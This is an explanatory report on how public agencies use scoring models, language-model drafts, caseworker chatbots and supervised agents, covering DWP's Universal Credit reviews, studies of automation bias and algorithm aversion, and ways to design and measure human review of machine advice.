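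The blend also lets DWP compare the model with random selection. The model was about three times as good at identifying fraud risk, whereas the model in the invented office was nearly eight times as good, so a real agency may not do as well as the invented one. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. A review delayed a claimant's payment by a median of one day, and the model referred too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from non-UK nationals.

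### The Universal Credit reviews

DWP has a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, for people who already receive Universal Credit. An agent asks the claimant for evidence and then interviews her by telephone. She has two weeks to send the evidence, and DWP may suspend her payments if she misses the deadline. The programme grew from seven agents in February 2022 to about 6,000 by 2024-25. When the National Audit Office examined it, DWP was choosing cases by simple rules or at random.

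In November 2026, DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine learning model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objected that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The article attributes the figure to the group's research, but it also appears in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Agents completed 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. They recorded an incorrect claim in 243,600 of them, including claims on which DWP had paid too little, and found nothing wrong in the other 906,000 or so.

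These reviews took place before the disclosed test, so the 21% is the baseline the new model has to beat, not a measure of its performance. The figure counts claims that agents recorded as incorrect, and nobody outside the programme has confirmed that they all were.

Whether 21% is low depends on the base rate, which is hard to establish. In 2024-25, the reviews found errors in 20% of cases, while DWP's random sample for its annual statistics found errors in 24%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the random sample counts any discrepancy of 10p or more and the reviews look for larger errors. DWP's own equality analysis concluded that targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error than no targeting. If that comparison uses the same definition of error as the 20%, random reviews would find errors in about 8% of claims, and the rules would find them two and a half times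 as often.

The best-known error figure for Universal Credit can't be used as the base rate either, because it is a share of money and the base rate in the formula is a share of claims. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments at 8.5% of the benefit's spending in 2025-26. If all claims were the same size, that could mean that 8.5% of them were entirely false, or that 34% were each overpaid by a quarter of the amount paid.

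The share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% in 2022-23 to 24% and then 20%, while the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 a year to 924,000. The share would fall if DWP started with the most suspicious claims and worked down, as the invented office does when it lowers its threshold. It could also have fallen because overpayments were falling across Universal Credit as a whole, or because thousands of agents were new to the work. A lack of time for each case is a less likely explanation, since agents completed about one case per working day in 2024-25.

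The cost of these staff is easier to measure. DWP spent around £358 million on the programme in its first three financial years, or about £310 per review and £1,500 per incorrect claim. It estimates that correcting the errors it found will save £1,168 million, including future overpayments prevented, or about £3.30 for each pound spent. Sir Peter Schofield, then DWP's most senior official, told Parliament in a correction to his earlier evidence that the programme "was initially expected to deliver a 1:7 return". The two ratios may not count savings in the same way, but the gap suggests that an agency shouldn't budget for more reviewers based on early forecasts.

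DWP told its critics that its staff will always make the decisions on cases selected for review, that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, and that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. It also said it would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. The promise about staff matters to anyone whose payments might stop, but it doesn't answer the objection about needless reviews, because the burden on a claimant begins when DWP selects her case, before staff decide anything about her payments.

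That burden can be severe. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim DWP reviewed repeatedly from August 2024, although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but twice started a new one sooner. It was told that the first review had led her to attempt suicide, and has since apologised and said she will face no more reviews. The first review also led to a demand for nearly £2,000. It ended too late to be included in the 21%, but it would count as a success by the same measure.

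One case can't show how common such harm is. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the programme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review and concluded that the programme raises significant questions about fair process. Neither source puts a figure on the harm from a needless check, but they make it hard to treat that harm as trivial when setting a threshold.

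A few weeks before the disclosure, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked in Parliament how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year, what share of the referrals proved right, and how the results differed between groups such as age or disability. The reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This can be literally true despite the test, because a Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is correct, and an agent who suspects fraud then refers it to investigators. But the reply gave none of the figures Spencer had asked for, which anyone would need to judge the model.

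If the model works, DWP will have to decide whether to find more incorrect claims or carry out fewer reviews. Suppose the model raises the share of reviews that find an error from 20% to 30%. With 924,000 reviews a year, DWP could find about 92,000 more incorrect claims, or find as many as it does now with about 308,000 fewer reviews. Its target of saving £13.6 billion by March 2030 gives it a strong reason to find more.

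## Designing the review so that officials weigh the machine's advice

DWP's promise that staff will always make the decisions protects claimants only if staff notice when the model is wrong and feel free to disagree with it. This depends partly on what the screen shows, when it shows it, and how much extra work it takes to disagree.

### Three ways to misuse advice

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. If a caseworker cuts a payment on the machine's advice even though the payslips in the file support the claimant, she makes what psychologists call an error of commission. If she misses a forged payslip because the machine did not flag the claim, she makes an error of omission.

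Selective adherence means that officials follow the output mainly when it fits what they already believed, for example about claimants of foreign origin. Unwarranted disregard means that they reject or ignore output that is better than the judgement that replaces it. One well-known cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms people.

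An agency can't detect any of these from how often staff agree with the model. They might agree on 90% of cases because they copy it, or because both are usually right. Suppose that senior investigators in the benefits office re-examine 200 flagged claims whose files already contained the decisive payslips. They find that 100 claims were faulty and 100 were sound. The reviewers' earlier decisions might then show one of these patterns:

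| What the reviewers were doing | Flags confirmed on the 100 faulty claims | Flags confirmed on the 100 sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the flag against the file | 90 | 10 |
| Automation bias | 90 | 80 |
| Unwarranted disregard | 20 | 10 |
| Selective adherence | 90 | 30 |

The office can detect selective adherence only by splitting the figures by claimant group. The 30 wrongly confirmed flags might consist of 5 out of 50 for claimants with local names and 25 out of 50 for those with foreign names. The table also leaves out errors of omission, which the office can find only by checking claims that the model didn't flag.

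### Whether officials copy the machine

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, the first two preregistered. Participants played members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the others that consultants had.

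Among 605 citizens in the first experiment, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. In the third, 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%). They answered in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and about a third mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

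These results count against the idea that officials trust a machine more than a human expert. They are weaker evidence about daily work, because the participants made a single decision with the contradictory evidence side by side on the screen, while a caseworker usually has to look for it. It also isn't clear that the participants were right to reject the score, since the researchers had told everyone that it was 95% accurate.

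A software fault in Allegheny County provides evidence from real decisions. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, so hotline staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Staff could still open the correct records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did up to December 2017.

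Staff apparently noticed risks that the displayed scores missed, and so avoided many errors of omission. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, but only about 30% otherwise. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

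The evidence on errors of commission is less reassuring. Staff investigated 66% of the referrals that displayed a "mandatory" flag, which they needed a supervisor's approval to ignore, and 57% of those where the fault had produced the flag. The difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that staff could spot false alarms. When Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the fault in a longer paper with the same main title, they had only 41 referrals with a wrongly displayed flag, which gives the 57% rate a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

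The reanalysis also offers weak evidence that these flags influenced staff. Wrongly flagged families were more likely to be investigated than similar families without a flag, and less likely to need services afterwards, though neither result met the study's standard of significance. The fault also did not affect families at random, and those whose scores it lowered seem to have been at higher risk anyway. The case therefore shows that staff did not copy the machine's advice indiscriminately, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how often they correct its mistakes.

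Other research suggests that people correct some mistakes more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study in which Maryland judges received sentencing recommendations that contained clerical errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but went along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that Sele and Chugunova found people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

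### Whether they follow it selectively

In the second Dutch experiment, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname for about half of the participants. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as selective adherence, but the result is fragile. If the surname had no effect, a gap this large would occur in the predicted direction about 4% of the time, and in either direction about 8% of the time. Most of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced them, the rates were 11.6% and 10.6%, although the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance.

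The civil servants, by contrast, dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often, by 5.0% to 8.3%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to greater awareness of discrimination after the scandal. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

In real decisions, too, officials' discretion can increase or reduce racial disparities. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that some bail judges followed lenient recommendations more than others did. As a result, the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. In Allegheny County, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues found that the tool acting alone at the same overall rate would have sent 66% of referrals involving Black children for investigation and 51% of the rest, while staff sent 62% and 53%.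 The staff's gap of nine points was the same as before the county had the tool. An agency therefore can't assume that officials' discretion will reduce or increase discrimination, and has to check its own records.

A belief about a single case can have the same effect as a belief about a group. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare caseworkers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. During a trial, the county randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20 after forming an initial view. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports, only some of which had scores.

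When the score agreed with the team, the caseworkers noted this and moved on without criticising the score. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away by suggesting that the tool lacked context or gave too much weight to a family's history or to a single factor such as alcohol.

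Some of these objections were sound. The tool didn't use information from the new report, so its score couldn't reflect an injury that a teacher had just seen. But this limitation applies equally when the score matches the team's judgment. If a low score means little because the family has no recorded history, it is as weak a reason to close a case as it is to doubt the decision to open one.

The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided against investigating an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 prompted a caseworker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already investigating the family.

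### Whether they disregard better advice

The clearest evidence that officials wrongly disregard a machine's advice comes from restaurant inspectors. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) examines a pilot in a city inspections department, which an earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), identifies as Boston's. In early 2016, inspectors each listed restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. The city combined the inspectors' top choices with those of two algorithms, shuffled them, and asked inspectors to work down the resulting list. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other, a machine learning model, also used data from Yelp, a review website.

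The inspectors had the final say over which restaurants to visit, and they favored their own rankings. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a 2022 working paper by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, reports that they visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 29% of those that only the simple algorithm had ranked there and 27% of those that only the complex one had. Yet restaurants that only inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points, while both algorithms' choices averaged about five points more, equivalent to one extra serious violation such as inadequate refrigeration.

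Inspectors most often said that the recommendations ignored travel distance. This would have been a good reason to override them, but an unvisited restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one the inspector went to next. The restaurants inspectors chose were not clearly more overdue for a visit, nor did they have more serious violations. Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to pursue other goals, without improving the results. Nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were, so following the lists might have helped the city less than these figures suggest. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation for the overrides, because the city had told inspectors only that data had helped to choose the extra restaurants. Inspectors seem to have preferred their own rules of thumb, such as visiting older businesses.

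Officials do not disregard child welfare scores as completely as the Douglas County transcripts might suggest. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, though this effect faded over time. It did not reduce investigations of higher-risk referrals. Vaithianathan's research centre helped to develop the Douglas County tool, but a promoter of such tools would have wanted a stronger result.

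### What the reviewer sees, and when

An official who records her own judgement before she sees the score can't copy it. The agency also learns whether the score later changed her mind, and whether it should have. But people may defend a view once they have committed to it. Douglas County's caseworkers reached a view first and almost never changed it, and Boston's inspectors ranked restaurants themselves first and then favoured their own choices. Neither case included a group that saw the machine's advice first, so the order may not have been the cause. Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from experiments on the order.

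It therefore seems best to ask the reviewer for a provisional judgement that is easy to revise. Before the score appears, she could privately record her judgement and a fact that would change her mind. This is harder in a benefits office that reviews only flagged claims, because she already knows that the model flagged the claim. The office would have to mix in unflagged claims, as DWP does with requests for advances.

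Displaying uncertainty is meant to stop reviewers from treating a score as more exact than it is. Lee and colleagues show why this matters in an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university, a different setting from a benefits office or child welfare team. They built two models with the same method and similar accuracy but slightly different training data, and the models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions staff would see. A more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely.

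This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model. But staff who ignored the scores would have produced the same result, and a university gains nothing from scores its staff ignore. The experiment also did not test whether displaying uncertainty helps, because staff saw one score without a range or any sign that another model disagreed.

Officials may not use the extra numbers they are shown. In Douglas County, the screen displayed both the score and the percentage of children with that score who were likely to enter foster care within two years, but caseworkers discussed only the score. The percentage was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20, so a score of 12 out of 20 means a chance far below 60%. An agency could display the percentage prominently and leave out the 20-point scale.

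Showing a range around the percentage might also help, but it could give reviewers another excuse to ignore a score they dislike. A plain statement may be more useful. For example, if the threshold for flagging a claim is 0.25 and equally good versions of the benefits model would have scored it anywhere from 0.14 to 0.48, the screen could show a note that some versions would not have flagged it.

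Explanations can help a reviewer find a mistake in the data. If Allegheny's tool had displayed the facts behind each score, hotline staff might have noticed the false zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider that staff might instead have trusted the neat summary and stopped opening the original records. They cite research in which explanations of Facebook's news feed helped people understand how it worked but not whether its output was correct, and in other research explanations misled people.

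The safest explanation therefore helps the caseworker check the score rather than persuading the caseworker to accept it. For the warehouse worker's claim, the screen could show the income on the claim form, the income in the tax record and the date of that record, with links to both documents. It could also note that the model's data included no payslips. The caseworker could then see that the tax record might be out of date, which would not be clear from an explanation such as "high risk because of an income mismatch".

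### Who has to give reasons

If officials must give reasons only when they override the model's advice, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Many agencies would find it natural to require written reasons for overrides, and Government Technology's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion*, an opinion piece about health inspections, calls for "documented exceptions" of this kind. Written reasons discourage overrides based on a whim, and the agency can learn from them.

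Suppose that getting a decision right rather than wrong is worth 20 minutes of effort to a caseworker, and that she believes the model is wrong with probability p. Without any paperwork, she overrides it whenever p is above 50%. If an override requires an eight-minute note, she overrides it only when

20p − 20(1 − p) > 8

which means that p must be above 70%. She will therefore accept advice that she thinks has a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

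In the benefits office, clearing a flagged claim counts as an override, so a rule that requires reasons only for overrides makes it harder to clear a claimant than to confirm the flag. Most of this burden would fall on honest claimants, because 61% of the flags at the original threshold are false alarms.

Fear of blame can have the same effect as paperwork. Allegheny's rule required a supervisor's approval to ignore a mandatory flag but not to follow it, so Fogliato and colleagues suspect it encouraged errors of commission. In Douglas County, caseworkers who wanted to close a case worried that a supervisor might reverse them because of the score. The pressure to agree doesn't always favour the harsher decision. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases, which is consistent with the recommendations protecting judges from blame if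 a released person went on to commit a violent offence.

Requiring caseworkers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the model removes the difference in paperwork, at least in principle. If agreeing also takes an eight-minute note, the caseworker again overrides the model whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. But if she can agree by pasting in a stock sentence in one minute, she still needs to be about 68% sure the model is wrong before she overrides it. The rule works only if both notes take similar effort, so the form could require each note to cite a fact from the file, such as the date and amount on a payslip, instead of repeating the score. Writing eight-minute notes for the 7,750 flags in the larger benefits office would take about 6% of the caseworkers' review time.

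Even if agreeing with the model takes as much paperwork as overriding it, caseworkers will still have a reason to agree if a supervisor reads only the overrides, or if a mistake is embarrassing only when the caseworker departed from the model. The supervisor should check a random sample of both agreements and overrides, and treat a wrong agreement as seriously as a wrong override. Where one outcome is clearly more harmful to the person, the agency can instead require extra work for that outcome. For example, a benefits office could have a second caseworker check every decision against a claimant. This wouldn't work as well in child protection, where both a needless investigation and a missed case of abuse can do serious harm.

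### Discussion and training

Group discussion gives a doubtful colleague a chance to speak. In Douglas County, both decisions that changed did so because one caseworker objected after seeing the score. But in the same meetings, teams also developed shared excuses for ignoring scores and sometimes made a game of guessing them. The transcripts don't include caseworkers deciding alone, so they can't show whether groups do better.

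A group could make better use of the score if each member wrote down their view before anyone spoke. One member could then argue for the score when the team disagreed with it and against it when the team agreed. This would address the one-sided scepticism in the transcripts. It would also take more of the officials' time, so an agency may want to reserve it for serious or disputed cases.

Training can give staff better reasons for doubting a score. All the caseworkers in Douglas County had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records the tool used. Several expected parents' criminal histories to raise scores, but the tool didn't use those records. A team that dismisses a high score because of a father's old drink-driving conviction is correcting for something that never affected the score.

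A better course would use the agency's own past cases to show where the model tends to fail and what in the file could have revealed the mistake. It should also include cases in which the model was right and the official who overrode it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, so a course made up only of the model's failures could lead officials to disregard its advice without good reason. The analyst would have to update the examples whenever the model changed.

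New staff may need to practice without the model before they use it. Many of Allegheny's hotline workers had learned to interpret family records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would be as good at correcting its mistakes. An agency could have new caseworkers decide old cases without seeing the scores, then compare their decisions with the results of full investigations.

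### Why the override rate proves little

Managers cannot safely infer from a low override rate that staff trust a good model, or from a high one that staff think for themselves, because the rate also changes when the analyst moves the threshold. In the larger benefits office, caseworkers who never made a mistake would override 46% of flags at the higher threshold, 61% at the original one and 78% at the lower one.

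Comparing reviewers at the same threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong on 150. Four reviewers handle equivalent sets of cases:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 80 | 890 |
| B | 200 | 60 | 140 | 770 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 2 | 866 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 850 |

The agency should measure whether overrides are right more often than the advice they replace. Overrides of yes-or-no advice meet this test when more than half of them are right. Reviewers A and B have the same override rate, but A's overrides are right 60% of the time and B's 30%, so A improves on the model and B makes the results much worse. If a miss and a false alarm do different amounts of harm, the agency should weight them accordingly.

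The agency also needs to know how much of the model's wrong advice each reviewer corrects. C's overrides are right 90% of the time, but she corrects only 18 of the model's 150 mistakes, while A corrects 120. An agency that looked only at the share of overrides that were right would prefer C, although A makes more correct decisions.

To calculate these figures, the agency must find out what the right answer was in each case it checks. It can draw a random sample of both overrides and agreements and give the files to an investigator who can't see the score or the first decision. If it checks only the overrides, it will miss the bad advice that reviewers accepted and will again give them a reason to agree. For a ranked list, the city can inspect some of the restaurants that inspectors skipped and compare the results with those from the restaurants they chose. In child protection, a later decision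 to offer services is only a rough guide to whether a referral deserved investigation, and whether children end up safer is a separate question.

Small samples of overrides can mislead. If 60 out of 100 overrides are right, the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. If 12 out of 20 are right, the range widens to about 39% to 81%, which is too wide to judge an individual caseworker fairly. The agency will usually learn more by pooling overrides from all caseworkers and sorting them by the reason given. If overrides that cite a new payslip are right 85% of the time and those that cite an impression of the claimant only 40%, the head of the office can let caseworkers override on the basis of a payslip without a second opinion but ask for one when they rely on an impression.

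## Working with machines that draft, answer or act

Counting right and wrong overrides works when the model's output is a score or a yes-or-no recommendation. If the model writes a refusal letter, the caseworker may keep 19 sentences and change one, and it isn't clear whether that counts as an override. If the model also sends the letter, it may be too late to override anything by the time she opens the file.

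A large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can do either job. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions itself, such as requesting documents or updating a record. (DWP's telephone agents are people.)

### Why a draft is harder to check than a score

The benefits office could trade misses against false alarms by moving its scoring model's threshold, but a letter has no such setting. Suppose a refusal letter makes 20 factual statements and each is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, 18% of the letters contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰), usually in an otherwise sound text.

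Checking a drafted letter for errors can take as long as writing the letter. If a caseworker needs 40 minutes to write one herself, for example, she saves no time with a draft that takes 10 minutes to read and contains 20 statements, each of which takes 90 seconds to check against the evidence. The office saves time only if she checks less or if checking gets easier. If every statement linked to the right page of the file and each check took 30 seconds, she would finish in 20 minutes. But links don't help with omissions, so she has to read the file to discover that a draft leaves out an important fact.

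Claims about time saved often leave out the time people spend checking the machine's work. *AI can help government work better*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the head of the research firm Mathematica, cites an estimate from King County, Washington, where software removes personal details from older residents' property tax applications. Officials there estimate that each application takes under five seconds, down from 30 minutes. Nobody can check in five seconds that no personal details remain, so the estimate covers only the software's work.

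Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, has tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less per case reviewing transcripts. That implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one, by the officials' own records. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, and some officials said they saved little time because of this.

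In a sample of decisions, quality was similar with and without the summaries. But technical specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore can't show what officials would do with the flawed summaries they would receive without this check.

Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in their briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* that officials have no duty to check a summary against its source and that applicants can't see or correct the summary. They also cite a survey in which 23% of users lacked full confidence in the summaries, but that was only about six of the 26 people who answered. The minister Alex Norris had told Parliament in April 2026, when the tool came into operation, that officials must read all the evidence before deciding (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2026). This requirement is consistent with the objection about checking, since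 an official can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary.

If she does read all 50 pages, it is less clear where the 23 minutes come from. Officials described the summary as a refresher, so perhaps they read the transcript once and then didn't have to reread it. The Home Office could find out by recording how long officials keep the transcript open. It could also show applicants the summaries of their interviews, because they are well placed to notice what is missing.

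A model may also make the most mistakes in the cases that take longest to check. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* describes a test on 6,031 notes from 100 families' files at a Canadian child welfare agency. A small language model and a researcher each labelled whether every note showed work towards a goal in the family's service plan. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 for cases that closed within 145 days and 0.40 for those that lasted 233 to 387 days. Of the notes that the researcher considered irrelevant to the plan, the model labelled 27% as relevant in the shorter cases and 47% in the longer ones.

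A newer model would probably avoid some of these errors, such as failing to recognise a hospital's acronym. Other errors came from the nature of the casework. In long cases, new problems often made the plan outdated. One plan called for separated parents to see a mediator, but their caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. The researchers had to ask agency staff whether this counted as progress, and the staff could see arguments both ways. Even a better model can't label such a case correctly if the agency hasn't decided what counts as progress.

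### What caseworkers did with an assistant's answers

Nava, a company that builds software for public services, developed a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Chen, Esposito and colleagues estimate in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that it improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment behind that figure in more detail in *LLMs in social services*.

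The 125 participants worked for nonprofit organisations and did not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside every question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions would be wrong.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Questions they got right |
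|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70%, a gain of 21 percentage points, or about 44% in relative terms. The 40% must therefore be a relative gain, since a gain of 40 percentage points would have brought them to 89%. Nava's actual chatbot got 85% of the study's questions right, so the 80–93% row is the best guide to its effect, although that row covers only 17 people. The chatbot's accuracy fell to 76% when it had to answer in its own words, as it would in real use.

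The gain may be smaller in daily work, because the researchers asked participants not to use Google or other outside tools. A caseworker who can look up a rule would probably get more than 49% right without a chatbot.

Wrong suggestions did serious damage. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion as well as a correct one. Caseworkers got 38% of these questions right without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. The fall was steepest on easy questions, where the control group got 75% right. A correct suggestion raised this to 85.4%, but a wrong one lowered it to 29.7%. If a is the share of suggestions that are correct, the assistant helps on easy questions only when

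85.4a + 29.7(1 − a) > 75

which means that a must exceed 81%. On hard questions, where the control group got only 22.4% right, the same calculation gives 17%.

The first of these figures is rough. Only four questions counted as easy, and the researchers sorted questions by the control group's scores, which makes that group look somewhat better on the easy ones than it really was. But the difference between easy and hard questions makes sense, because an assistant can add little where staff already know the answer. An office could offer the assistant for unusual questions but not for routine ones.

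Caseworkers also ignored good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right, a shortfall that Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they followed good and bad chatbots about equally often. Automation bias and unwarranted disregard therefore both seem to have arisen here because caseworkers couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Urging them to trust the chatbot more would reduce unwarranted disregard but worsen automation bias.

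Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing the exact passage from the policy manual so that a caseworker can check the answer. They had not yet tested whether this improves accuracy, and checking would take time. The suggestions in the experiment saved almost no time, as the median per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

Sixty-one caseworkers took part in a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot, which linked to its sources, during their ordinary work. About 65% of those with access used it. Chen and colleagues report that these users sent an average of 14 questions each, or one a week, and that use declined over time. However accurate a tool is, it can't improve many of the staff's answers if they consult it only once a week.

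Nava has also built an agent that fills in forms. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes a pilot with about a dozen staff at a Riverside County commission for children and families. While a caseworker talks to a client, the agent searches the organisation's records and completes the benefit application. It first lists what is missing, then marks every field it has filled and explains where the information came from. The caseworker corrects the form and approves it. The only evidence so far is favourable accounts at a webinar Nava hosted. But the design addresses the checking problem well, because a marked field is much easier to verify than a sentence in a long summary.

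### An agent that deals with customers directly

The closest large field experiment on supervised agents took place at a company. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024 on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Taobao had used a model earlier that year that drafted messages for workers to send, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. The agent in the experiment talked to customers and carried out the service itself.

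Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise the agent on standard problems and handle all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 worked without the agent. Software monitored the agent's chats and transferred one to the supervisor if the agent got stuck or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also step in whenever they chose.

The supervising workers' chats became about 3% shorter overall, with no clear change in ratings or in how many customers came back with the same problem within a week. The overall effect was bound to be small because only 5.8% of chats were suitable for the agent. Those chats became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. Ratings for the other chats rose by 0.09, apparently because workers had less to do and so switched away from them less often.

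The agent started 11,069 chats, and people had to take 65% of them over. The table compares these chats with similar ones that people handled from the start. It converts the paper's duration figures from changes in a logarithm to percentages.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |
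| Software handed over a problem the agent couldn't solve | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |

When the agent finished alone, customers were no more likely to contact the service again, but they clearly liked it less. An agency that tracked only repeat contacts would therefore miss the drop in satisfaction.

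Wang and colleagues conclude that help came too late for frustrated customers and that workers then made less effort with them. Workers sent these customers about nine messages after taking over, compared with ten for technical problems. The random assignment supports the overall results but not this explanation. Some customers may get annoyed more easily than others with the same problem, so some of the low ratings probably reflect the customers' temperament. It still seems sensible for a benefits office to let claimants ask for a person at any point, without having to sound angry first.

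Agents have improved a great deal since 2024 and would probably get stuck less often today. The stakes are also higher for a claimant, who may lose her rent money if she gives up, than for a shopper seeking a refund on a jacket.

### Whether a person must approve each step

In May 2026, Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, argued that AI would have to do some tasks without a person in the loop, because a person who has to start or stop each step "will always be your limiting factor". FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that the department's safety agency for trucking and bus companies carries out about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers. The agency believes that many fraudulent companies escape its checks. AI agents could request documents from companies and do other low-risk work.

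If each inspection led to one request and a person took two minutes to approve it, the approvals would take about 16,700 hours a year, or the work of ten full-time staff. If an agent made ten such requests per inspection, approving them would take a hundred staff.

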